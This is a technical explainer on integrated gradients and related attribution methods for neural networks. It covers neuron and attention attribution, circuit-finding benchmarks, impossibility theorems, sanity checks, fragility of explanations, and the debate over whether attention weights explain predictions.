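Reasoning models write long chains of steps before they answer, and scores for single tokens are hard to interpret at that length. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) scores tokens against a padding baseline and groups them into segments. A segment's strength is the sum of its tokens' absolute scores divided by the square root of the number of tokens. Four tokens with scores of 0.2 each have a strength of 0.8/2 = 0.4. Scores of 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2 give the same strength, although they sum to zero, so the method also measures how consistently a segment's scores share the same sign.

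A full table for a 10,000-token trace would take 500,000 passes at 50 steps per token. Explaining only the final answer requires fewer passes, though each one still has to process the whole trace.

### Neurons and layers

IG can also divide the output among a network's internal parts. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define a neuron's conductance as the part of the IG scores that flows through it. For a neuron y,

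Condʸ(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ] dα

The chain rule splits the gradient into the effect of the input on the neuron and the effect of the neuron on the output. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer sum to F(x) − F(x′), so an analyst can apply the completeness check at every layer. In a transformer, the residual connections that carry vectors past a layer must count as part of it, or the total will leave out part of this difference.

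For example, let a neuron's activation be y = 2x and the model's output be F = min(y, 1), with x going from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The output stops rising at x = 1/2. At x = 1, the gradient of F with respect to y is 0, so multiplying it by the activation gives 0. Conductance also includes the first half of the path, where the slope of F with respect to y is 1 and the slope of y with respect to x is 2. Their product is 2, so the neuron gets 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

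The sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂y/∂xᵢ equals dy/dα, the rate at which the neuron's value changes along the path. Conductance is therefore the integral of ∂F/∂y × dy/dα, which is a path method applied to neurons. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) used this equivalence to reduce the computation. A program can record each neuron's value at every step and multiply its change between steps by the gradient ∂F/∂y.

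Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image network by training small classifiers on a few of its filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern. With five filters, the classifiers averaged 69% accuracy when the filters were selected using conductance, 57% using gradient × activation and 47% using activation alone. In another test, gradient × activation predicted the effect of removing a filter better than conductance did, with a correlation of 0.92 compared with 0.79. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that this test favours gradient × activation because removing one filter at a time resembles a gradient calculation.

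*IG-Lens* (2026) divides a token's probability among a transformer's layers. It takes the vector at one position after each layer, converts it into a probability using the model's final output step, and integrates along straight lines between these vectors. Each layer's score equals the probability after that layer minus the probability after the previous one, so the scores sum exactly to the total change in probability and can be computed without integration. They show at which layers the answer becomes readable at that position. This differs from the effect of removing a layer, because an early layer can supply information that later layers need without itself making the answer more readable.

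### Using attention weights as the input

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, apply IG to the attention weights instead of the embeddings. They treat one layer's weights as the input and integrate from zero to their actual values. For head h, the scores are

Attrₕ(A) = Aₕ ⊙ ∫₀¹ [∂F(αA) / ∂Aₕ] dα

A contains the weights of all heads in the layer, Aₕ is the matrix for one head, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each connection's score is its attention weight times the average gradient. For example, a weight of 0.9 with an average gradient of 0.01 scores 0.009, while a weight of 0.1 with an average gradient of 2 scores 0.2. The second connection scores higher despite its smaller weight because the output responds to it more strongly.

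In one of BERT's attention heads, Hao and colleagues found large attention weights between tokens and the marker that separates two sentences, but these connections got low attribution scores. The model had classified the sentences as contradictory, and the highest scores linked "don't" in one to "I know" in the other. With 20 steps, the calculation took about a second for a 128-token text.

They also used the scores to choose which attention heads to remove. They ranked each head by its largest score, averaged over 200 examples, and compared this ranking with one that uses the gradient at the actual weights only. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT with a tenth of its heads kept about 60% accuracy when they ranked heads by IG, and about 40% when they used the single gradient. The two methods were closer on other tasks.

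The zero baseline is questionable here too. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so a row of zeros never occurs in normal use. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) points out that zero attention is also not neutral for the whole model, because other heads and residual connections may stay active. If another layer can supply the same information, setting one layer's attention to zero may hardly change the output, in which case that layer's scores will sum to nearly zero.

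### Scoring connections in circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out a particular task. Its nodes are usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and its edges are the connections between them. To find a circuit, researchers need to know how strongly the parts of a network affect each other.

*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for using IG between hidden layers. The usual axioms allow more than one path, so the post adds a requirement. If we rotate a layer's coordinates until its activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis must get all the credit. A straight line from zero stays on the axis, while any other path leaves it and can give credit to directions in which the layer is not active. The proof relies on the incomplete 2017 argument that only path methods satisfy the usual axioms, so it also needs the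 later correction.

Apollo Research had no principled way to choose the baseline. Zero is convenient. The average activation over a dataset is also reasonable, but averages can be inconsistent between layers. For example, if a ReLU receives −1 for one text and 1 for another, its average input is 0. Its output for an input of 0 is 0, but its average output over the two texts is 0.5.

Averaging scores across many texts can hide a connection's effect, because scores of 1 on one text and −1 on another average to zero. Apollo Research instead takes the square root of the average squared score, which gives 1 in this example, but the combined scores no longer satisfy completeness. One commenter on the post doubts that scores need to add up and sees no reason to care about gradients near the baseline.

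Whether IG saves compute depends on how many connections the analyst wants to score. Testing one connection directly takes a single forward pass, which is less compute than IG needs. But there are 589,824 possible connections between two layers of 768 units, and IG with 10 steps can score all of them in about 7,680 forward and backward passes.

Hanna and colleagues use IG to improve edge attribution patching (EAP), an approximation for finding circuits. EAP estimates what would happen if one edge carried its activation from a contrast prompt. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

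(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(s)

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the original prompt s, z′ᵤ is its output on the contrast prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v. Scoring all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The score is a form of gradient × input, and it fails in the same way when the gradient at the original prompt is close to zero.

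EAP-IG replaces that gradient with the average gradient over several blends of the two prompts' embeddings. Hanna and colleagues found that five blends were enough. On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's. EAP-IG can also use the divergence between the model's original and changed predictions as its target. EAP cannot, because the gradient of that divergence is zero at the original prompt, though not at the blends.

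EAP-IG differs slightly from IG on the internal activations because it multiplies the average gradient by the total change in u, even though u may change unevenly along the path. For example, let u = x² and F = u², with x going from 0 to 1. The gradient of F with respect to u is 2u = 2x², which averages 2/3, so the score is 2/3 even though F rises by 1. A variant that blends the activations directly gives the correct score of 1, but it must run separately for each layer, so a 12-layer model needs about 60 passes instead of 5.

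### Benchmark results for circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for methods that find circuits. It covers four models and tasks such as arithmetic, science questions and working out who received an object in a sentence. The test replaces everything outside a circuit with activations from a contrast prompt and measures the logit difference between the right answer and the contrast prompt's answer. A circuit's faithfulness f is

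f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference for the circuit C, the full network N, or the empty circuit ∅. If these are 2.5, 4 and −2, then f = 4.5/6 = 0.75.

The benchmark averages over circuits of different sizes in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, and lower is better. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results on the private test set. Averaged over its eleven combinations of model and task, they are:

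| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.075 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.56 | 0.068 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 1.30 | 0.095 |

Blending the inputs improves CPR by about two thirds but hardly changes CMD. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer, so its output can favour that answer more strongly than the whole model's does. IG therefore seems more useful for finding components that support an answer than for reproducing the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model with a known circuit. In that model, EAP-IG with blended activations identified the correct edges with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.73 for EAP and 0.71 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

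Other methods have since outperformed it. Arad and colleagues describe a combination of three EAP variants and a learned mask that raised CPR from 1.85 to 2.43 for GPT-2 on the task of identifying the recipient. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) changes the rules for passing gradients backward through the network. On Llama 3.1, this gave the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two.

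By September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* led the benchmark with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns a ranking of components by training on circuits of many sizes, and its first training step produces, on average, a weighted form of IG. But CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits, and a value of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. On a measure that counts right answers and gives more weight to small circuits, IG came close to Matryoshka attribution or beat it, depending on the type of component.

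All these scores depend on the contrast prompt. Replacing "keys" with "key" isolates how the model handles number, while an unrelated noun would test something else. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks components without contrast prompts, using patterns that the gradients share across paraphrases of the same prompt. It reports results comparable to or better than those of EAP and its variants on twelve tasks with two small models.

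In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) also work without contrast prompts and use a single attention weight as the target. Their method, ACC++, is meant to explain why a head attends from one token to another. It splits each earlier component's output into simple signals, uses IG to score each signal's effect on the weight, and removes the highest-scoring signals until the weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process at earlier heads to trace where the removed signals came from.

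Explaining the weight after the softmax matters because each token's weight depends on every token's score. A signal that adds 1 to every score leaves all the weights unchanged, so IG gives it no credit, while a method that uses only the chosen token's score before the softmax would count it. For the recipient task on Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, the average circuit had 215 edges with ACC++, down from 7,086 with an earlier version. Franco and colleagues also changed how they define the signals, so the reduction is not due to IG alone.

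## What can integrated gradients fail to reveal about a model?

Integrated gradients can give inputs the same scores in two models that respond differently when one input is removed. Suppose two inputs each go from 0 at the baseline to 1. The function AND = x₁x₂ returns 1 only if both inputs are 1, while OR = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ returns 1 if at least one is. Both functions rise from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1).

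As in the earlier examples with x₁x₂, the gradient of AND with respect to each input rises from 0 to 1 along the straight line, so IG gives each input 1/2. The gradient of OR with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which falls from 1 to 0 but also averages 1/2. The same holds for x₂, so the scores are identical:

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| IG scores | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Output with both inputs | 1 | 1 |
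| Output after setting either input to 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant with low income and high debt, and integrated gradients (IG) gives the two factors equal scores. These scores don't show whether the applicant has to fix both problems or only one. If the model rejects only people who have both problems (AND), fixing either one reverses the decision. If it rejects anyone who has at least one (OR), the applicant has to fix both. The gradients along the path differ between the two functions, but IG keeps only their average, which can be the same for both.

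*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tests whether a vision-language model needs both of its inputs or could answer from either one, by comparing its answer to both inputs with its answer to each alone. If each input alone reproduces the joint answer, either was enough, and if neither does, the model needed both. This takes two extra runs for two inputs, but testing every combination of 20 inputs would take more than a million.

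### When scores are no better than guesses

The ambiguity goes well beyond AND and OR. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) studies what a user can infer about a model from its attributions. Its results cover every method that is complete and linear, including IG and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. The user might want to know how the output responds to small changes in a feature, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, or what a rejected applicant could change to get a better result (algorithmic recourse).

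Bilodeau and colleagues treat each of these tasks as a hypothesis test. For example, an applicant asks whether a slightly higher income would raise the model's score. A test is any rule that turns the attributions into a yes or a no. Its sensitivity is the probability that it returns yes when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is the probability that it returns no when the true answer is no. Both are measured on the model for which the rule does worst. Someone who ignores the attributions and says yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which sum to 1. The main theorem shows that no test based on the attributions can beat this:

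sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies outside the small region of inputs the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions. Neural networks easily meet the second condition.

Three functions of a single feature show why the theorem holds. The baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the user wants to know how each function behaves between 0.9 and 1.1.

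| Function | From 0 to 0.9 | From 0.9 to 1.1 | IG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises from 0 to 0.9 | Rises with slope 1 | 1 |
| B | Rises from 0 to 1.1 | Falls with slope 1 | 1 |
| C | Falls from 2 to 0.9 | Rises with slope 1 | −1 |

All three functions return 1 at the input. With only one feature, completeness makes the score equal to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. A and B therefore have the same score of 1, although a small increase in the feature raises A and lowers B. A and C behave identically in the region the user cares about, yet their scores have opposite signs. Suppose a user who sees a score of 1 predicts with probability p that a small increase in the feature will raise the output. The user is right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p, which is no better than guessing.

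The same trick works for IG with any number of features. We can add to any network a function of feature j alone that is 0 near the input and −c at the baseline. The network's behaviour near the input doesn't change, but because IG is linear, feature j's score increases by c and the other scores stay the same. Repeating this for every feature can produce any set of scores alongside any local behaviour, so even an elaborate rule that uses all the scores at once can't infer the local behaviour from them.

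### Experiments and a direct alternative

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested networks that weren't built to defeat the method. They repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data and checked whether the attributions could predict how the networks behaved. Predictions based on IG were close to random guessing in almost every case.

They recommend a simpler approach, which is to define the question precisely and then run the model repeatedly on the inputs that matter. For example, to find out whether a higher income would help, one can raise the income by various small amounts and see how the output changes.

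Running a small credit model many times takes little computation. The approach is harder to apply to a language model with a long prompt, because each evaluation takes more computation and the user has to decide what counts as a small change to a sentence.

### What the theorem implies for a trained network

The inequality means that every rule fails on some model. A trained network isn't chosen to make the rule fail, so the theorem doesn't prove that IG's scores are uninformative about that network. But it does show that completeness and linearity don't guarantee that the scores reflect local behaviour, so the user needs some other reason to believe they do.

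If we know the model's shape, a feature's score can show how the output changes with that feature. In a linear model, dividing the score by the feature's displacement gives the exact slope. If the output only ever rises or only ever falls as the feature grows, whatever the other features are doing, a nonzero score shows which. Functions B and C in the table don't meet this condition because they change direction between the baseline and the input. A deep network can do the same, and the experiments suggest that this happens often enough to matter.

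The theorem also doesn't apply when the question is about the baseline. If an analyst wants to know how much replacing "keys" with "key" changes a model's preference for a plural verb, completeness gives the total effect exactly. But the AND and OR example also compares the input with the baseline, and its individual scores don't show what happens when only one feature changes.

IG satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what anyone can infer from the resulting scores. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Their own explanation of why attributions fail fits the theorem better. They trace many failures to assumptions that users don't see, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions.

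Few papers respond directly to the theorem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem depends on complex functions with many linear pieces, and that the more surprising failures occur in simple functions with correlated features. But functions B and C have only two pieces each, so the ambiguity doesn't require much complexity. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features instead of single ones. For AND, one score of 1 for the pair is more informative than a score of 1/2 for each feature.

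The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more general defence. It coins the term "explainability perfectionism" for the view that people shouldn't rely on methods whose target nobody has perfectly defined, and it accepts the criticisms mostly as guidance for research. This is reasonable if a method has proved useful for the task at hand, but usefulness varies. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested whether attributions helped people in three realistic settings and found that they sometimes did, but not on ImageNet photographs. It also found that methods with better deletion scores weren't more useful to people.

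### Other properties that cannot coexist

Some users want a feature ranking that doesn't depend on the baseline. *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves that no method can have this property and also satisfy the axioms of completeness, additivity and dummy. The proof relies on Friedman's theorem, which doesn't carry over directly to networks, but a linear model is enough to show the conflict. Let F = 2x₁ + x₂, with an input of (1, 1). The baselines (0, 0) and (1, −2) both give an output of 0. The three axioms fix the scores as (2, 1) for the first baseline and (0, 3) for the second, so the ranking reverses.

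Fokkema (2023) proves that no method that returns a single attribution can always be both recourse-sensitive and robust, and gives a counterexample for IG. An attribution is recourse-sensitive if it points toward a change that would get the user a better result, and robust if it changes only gradually as the input does. For example, if the model's output has a valley, a person just left of the bottom should move left and a person just right of it should move right. Between them, the attribution must either jump or pass through zero, where it points to no change. Fokkema suggests returning a set of attributions instead of one.

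Retraining causes a similar problem when features are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical throughout the training data. One training run may produce the model F = x₁ and another F = x₂. At the input (1, 1), IG gives scores of (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second, and both are correct. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof in Lean that no ranking can be faithful to each such model, stable across them, and complete, meaning it orders every pair. Combining scores from many models can make a ranking more stable, but then it no longer describes any one model.

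IG also fails to distinguish the variables a model uses from those that predict the target on their own. A suppressor variable has no statistical association with the target but helps the model cancel noise in another variable. For example, one sensor records a signal of 3 plus noise of 2, and a second sensor records only the noise. The model F = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal. With a baseline of zero, IG gives the sensors scores of 5 and −2, although the second contains no information about the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists IG among many methods that give importance to such variables. The score correctly describes the model, but it would mislead a doctor who read it as evidence about a disease.

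### Randomising the weights

Before these theorems, researchers had asked a more basic question, which was whether attributions depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests:

- Replace the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compare the heat maps before and after.
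- Train a second network on randomly shuffled labels and compare its heat maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

A heat map that hardly changes when a model's weights are randomized can't help someone debug the model. The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its heat maps stayed nearly the same no matter how many layers had random weights.

In one example from an Inception network, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the scores before and after randomisation also remained substantial. But with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

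Adebayo and colleagues trace this to the multiplication by the input, which a linear model illustrates. Let an image have two black pixels and two white ones, (0, 0, 1, 1), with a black baseline:

| | Weights | IG scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.5, −0.3, 0.8, −0.6 | 0, 0, 0.8, −0.6 |
| Random model | −0.2, 0.9, −0.7, 0.5 | 0, 0, −0.7, 0.5 |

The scores' signs reverse, but their absolute values highlight the same two pixels because the other pixels equal their baseline values. The effect was especially strong for handwritten digits on a black background. An analyst who looked only at the picture could mistake the scores of a network trained on random labels for a sensible explanation.

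Later work mostly kept the tests but disagreed about how to interpret them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that IG's rank correlation fell close to zero once the network's last layer had random weights. The paper suggests that random weights may make the network less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient × input. In a network trained on random labels, the shape of a 3 was visible with the original method but not with the modified one.

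The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the tests as a necessary condition that even a naive method should meet, and calls IG's results "not so convincing". Passing wouldn't show that a method is accurate, since random scores that changed with every network would also pass. Developers of new methods still use the weight test. For instance, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports how its image model's heat maps change as the weights become random.

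For language models, these results are another reason to sum the scores of a token's embedding dimensions instead of taking their norm. The norm discards the signs, which were the part of IG's scores that depended most clearly on the weights.

### Changing the scores but not the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for tiny changes to an image that leave the network's label the same but alter the explanation. They attacked the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and IG on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet had classified correctly. Their attack works as follows:

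1. Choose a goal, such as lowering the scores of the pixels that now rank highest or moving the centre of the heat map.
2. Compute how a small change in each pixel would advance that goal.
3. Change every pixel slightly in the helpful direction, without exceeding a fixed limit.
4. Repeat for 300 rounds and keep the image that moves the explanation furthest without changing the label.

Step 2 needs the gradient of a gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. The researchers therefore replaced ReLU with softplus to design the images, which also worked against the original network. In one case, they moved the highest scores from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the network still labelled the picture a trailer truck.

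IG was the hardest of the three methods to attack, but it wasn't stable. For all three methods, even random changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel left, on average, less than 30% of the original 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. This measure is strict, because it falls even if a bright spot shifts by a few pixels. Still, the result matters for anyone who wants to use the scores as features in a second model, since that model would receive the noise as well.

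Ghorbani and colleagues trace the fragility to the number of input features. Suppose the output is g(w·x), where g is a curved function. A small change δ in the input changes every entry of the gradient by a relative amount of about w·δ × g″/g′. If one feature has a weight of 1, increasing that feature by 0.01 makes w·δ equal to 0.01. If 10,000 features have weights of 0.01 each, increasing every feature by 0.01 makes w·δ equal to 1, even though w has the same length in both cases. In this simple model, every entry of the gradient changes by the same factor, so the ranking of features stays the same. In a deep network, units respond differently to the change, so the ranking can change too.

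They don't conclude that the attribution methods are broken. The plain gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at the original image and at the altered one, and that sensitivity changes quickly between the two. On this view, fragile scores reflect a real property of the model, though users who expect similar images to have similar explanations will find them hard to use.

Text models have the same weakness. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) shows that small changes to a text can alter the explanations that IG and LIME, another attribution method, give for a classifier. It also cites work in which an attacker adds a second model to the original to distort the gradients. Such attacks are a concern when a model's supplier has a reason to hide how it works.

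### Training for stable attributions

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, tried to fix the problem by changing how networks learn. Their training objective adds a penalty to the usual loss ℓ:

ℓ(x) + λ × max ‖IG(x → x̃)‖₁

Here x̃ is any slightly altered copy of the training image x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. IG(x → x̃) divides the change in loss between the two images among the pixels, using the original image, not a black one, as the baseline. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values. Each training step searches for the altered copy with the largest penalty, then adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

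If the penalty used the plain sum of the scores, completeness would reduce it to ℓ(x̃) − ℓ(x). With λ = 1, the objective would be the largest loss on any altered copy, which is ordinary adversarial training, a standard way to make predictions robust. Adversarial training therefore already limits changes in attribution to some extent, but it permits large changes that cancel, such as scores of 3 and −3, which sum to zero even though their absolute values sum to 6.

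The largest improvement was on a dataset of flower photographs. The last column gives the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that stayed the same under an attack on the explanation:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Top pixels unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 0% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| IG penalty | 85.3% | 24.3% | 64.7% |
| IG penalty and adversarial | 82.4% | 47.1% | 66.3% |

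Adversarial training alone raises the share from 8% to 56%, which is most of the gain. The combined method adds another 10 points but has lower ordinary accuracy. On the other three datasets, its gain over adversarial training ranges from about 5 to 26 points.

Training was also difficult. The penalty involves second derivatives, which may be numerically unstable in deep networks. On handwritten digits, the IG penalty was still 10 to 20 when training stopped, while the ordinary loss was about 1. Chen and colleagues report that the problem is worse in deeper networks, so the results are weak evidence that the method would work on a large language model.

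According to *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018), adversarial training affects attributions partly because it tends to shrink the weights of features that are only weakly related to the label. In a one-layer network, IG divides the change in output among features in proportion to each feature's weight times its displacement from the baseline, so features with smaller weights get less credit and the explanation concentrates on fewer features.

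None of this makes IG more informative about an already trained network, because the method produces a different network. Stable attributions also aren't necessarily accurate, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a method that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable, even when the model relied on other parts of the image.

### Scoring pairs of features

Interaction methods address the AND and OR problem directly by giving scores to pairs of features. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced integrated Hessians, named after the table of a function's second derivatives. The idea is that IG's score for feature i is itself a function of the input, so one can apply IG to that score to find out how much feature j contributed to it. For two different features, this gives

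Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × [∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ] dα dβ

The second derivative measures how the output's sensitivity to one feature changes as another grows. Each feature has a main effect Γᵢᵢ, which is its IG score minus its interactions with the other features. The full table of main effects and interactions sums to F(x) − F(x′).

The second derivative is 1 everywhere for AND and −1 for OR. The average of αβ is 1/4, so the interactions are 1/4 and −1/4. XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one input is on, is an even clearer case. Its output is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), and IG gives both inputs a score of zero at each point.

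| Input (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG score of each input | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂ | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The sign of the interaction shows whether the inputs reinforce each other or overlap, but the sizes of the scores are harder to interpret. Neither input of AND has any effect alone, yet each gets a main effect of 1/4. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) instead defines an interaction as the part of the change in output that no smaller group of features can produce. By that definition, AND has an interaction of 1 and no individual effects, while OR has an effect of 1 for each input and an interaction of −1. The method then divides each interaction among its features in proportions that depend on the path.

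Interactions between words can show how they modify each other. Janizek and colleagues compared two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, with a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "not". Separate word scores wouldn't show that DistilBERT had learned to combine "not" and "bad".

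They also tested integrated Hessians on artificial data with 20 known interactions between pairs of features. They removed interactions in order of score, retrained the network and measured the increase in error. For one type of interaction, integrated Hessians found the strongest pairs sooner than every other method except a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, which extends Shapley values to pairs.

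ReLU networks need an extra step because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), without retraining the network. Here β is a fixed setting, unrelated to the integration variable above. A larger β brings softplus closer to ReLU but makes the integral harder to approximate. For a one-layer network, their upper bound on the number of points needed grows in proportion to β².

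The number of pairs is the larger obstacle. Integrated Hessians ran slower than existing methods when there were few features, but was more practical with 500, where the sampled Shapley index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours to process 1,000 examples. A 1,000-token prompt has 499,500 pairs of tokens. If each token has an embedding of 7,168 numbers, the prompt has about 26 trillion pairs of embedding values, so an analyst would have to combine dimensions or limit the calculation to a few tokens.

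Scores for pairs can still miss interactions among three features. Consider

F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 4(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 9x₁x₂x₃

Between (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), every main effect and pairwise interaction is zero, but setting any one input back to 0 changes the output from 0 to −2.

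## Are integrated gradients more faithful than attention weights?

IG comes closer than attention weights to measuring what drives a model's output, but experiments do not consistently show that its scores are more faithful. *Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared the two methods on two language models. IG did better on some tests and attention on others, and in one version of the experiment random scores beat both on several averages.

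Attention weights are never negative and don't depend on the output being explained, while IG gives signed scores for one chosen output. Each attention weight also belongs to one head in one layer, whereas IG covers every route from the input to the output. To compare the two, an analyst first has to reduce the attention weights to one number per token, and different ways of doing this can rank the tokens differently. Suppose one head gives three tokens weights of 0.4, 0.05 and 0.55, and another gives them 0.4, 0.55 and 0.05. The first token ranks highest by average weight (0.4 against 0.3 and 0.3) but lowest by maximum weight (0.4 against 0.55 and 0.55). An experiment comparing the methods therefore tests one way of summarising attention against IG with one baseline.

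### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights are a faithful explanation, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They mainly tested BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, followed by an attention layer that combines the word vectors into one.

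For the first condition, they ranked the words of each text by attention and by the size of the gradient, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. For the BiLSTMs, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. For a simpler network that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

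A likely reason for the difference is that a BiLSTM's vector for one word also contains information about its neighbours, so a weight on that vector isn't a weight on the word alone. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) supports this explanation. In all its models, attention correlated more strongly with the importance of these internal vectors than with that of the input words. Jain and Wallace computed the gradient at the input with the attention weights held fixed, so their result doesn't show how well attention agrees with IG.

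To test the second condition, they shuffled the attention weights and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the network's output was 0.01 with either set. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

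Serrano and Smith (2019) also altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and measured the effect on predictions. According to *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021), Serrano and Smith concluded that attention predicts the importance of input components, but too noisily to be a reliable guide.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlation but objected to the search for alternative weights. A network learns to compute its attention weights together with its other parameters. If an analyst inserts different weights for each text, the result no longer describes a network that anyone could have trained. They also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one. They proposed four tests, which they ran on BiLSTMs and scored with F1, a measure that combines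 precision and recall:

- Make all the attention weights equal. This lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 when predicting diabetes from hospital records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 when classifying news articles. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news data because a network that barely needs attention is a poor test of whether attention explains its predictions.
- Retrain the network from eight random starting points. Attention stayed similar for short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so finding very different weights for those patients is less surprising.
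- Give the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
- Train a second BiLSTM to make the same predictions with different attention. This was possible, but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. They also worked worse in the simpler network on three of four datasets. For long film reviews, F1 fell from 0.905 to 0.700.

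The third test shows that the weights contain useful information about which words matter, at least for these networks. The fourth test is harder to interpret. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that the second network had to copy the first one's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which may have pushed it toward similar attention.

Bai and colleagues showed that attention weights can indicate a text's label without highlighting the words that determine it. They trained a network on film reviews but let it attend only to the first five words and to four filler tokens, A, B, C and D, which were the same in every review. For positive reviews, the network put 68% of its attention on A. For negative reviews, it put 93% on B, C and D. The later layers could therefore use the attention pattern to identify the label. These weights would be excellent features for a second model that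 predicts the label, but useless as an explanation, since the filler tokens contain no information about the film.

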